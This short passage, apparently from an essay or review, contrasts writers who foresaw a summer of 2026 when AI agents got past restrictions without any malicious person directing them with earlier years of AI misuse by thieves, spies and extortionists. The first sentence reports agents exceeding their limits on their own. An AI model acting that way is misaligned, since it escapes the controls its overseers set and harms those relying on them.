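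These writers were better prepared than most for the summer of 2026, when agents got past restrictions without a malicious person directing them. They had less to say about the years before, when the harm came from thieves, spies and extortionists using AI.
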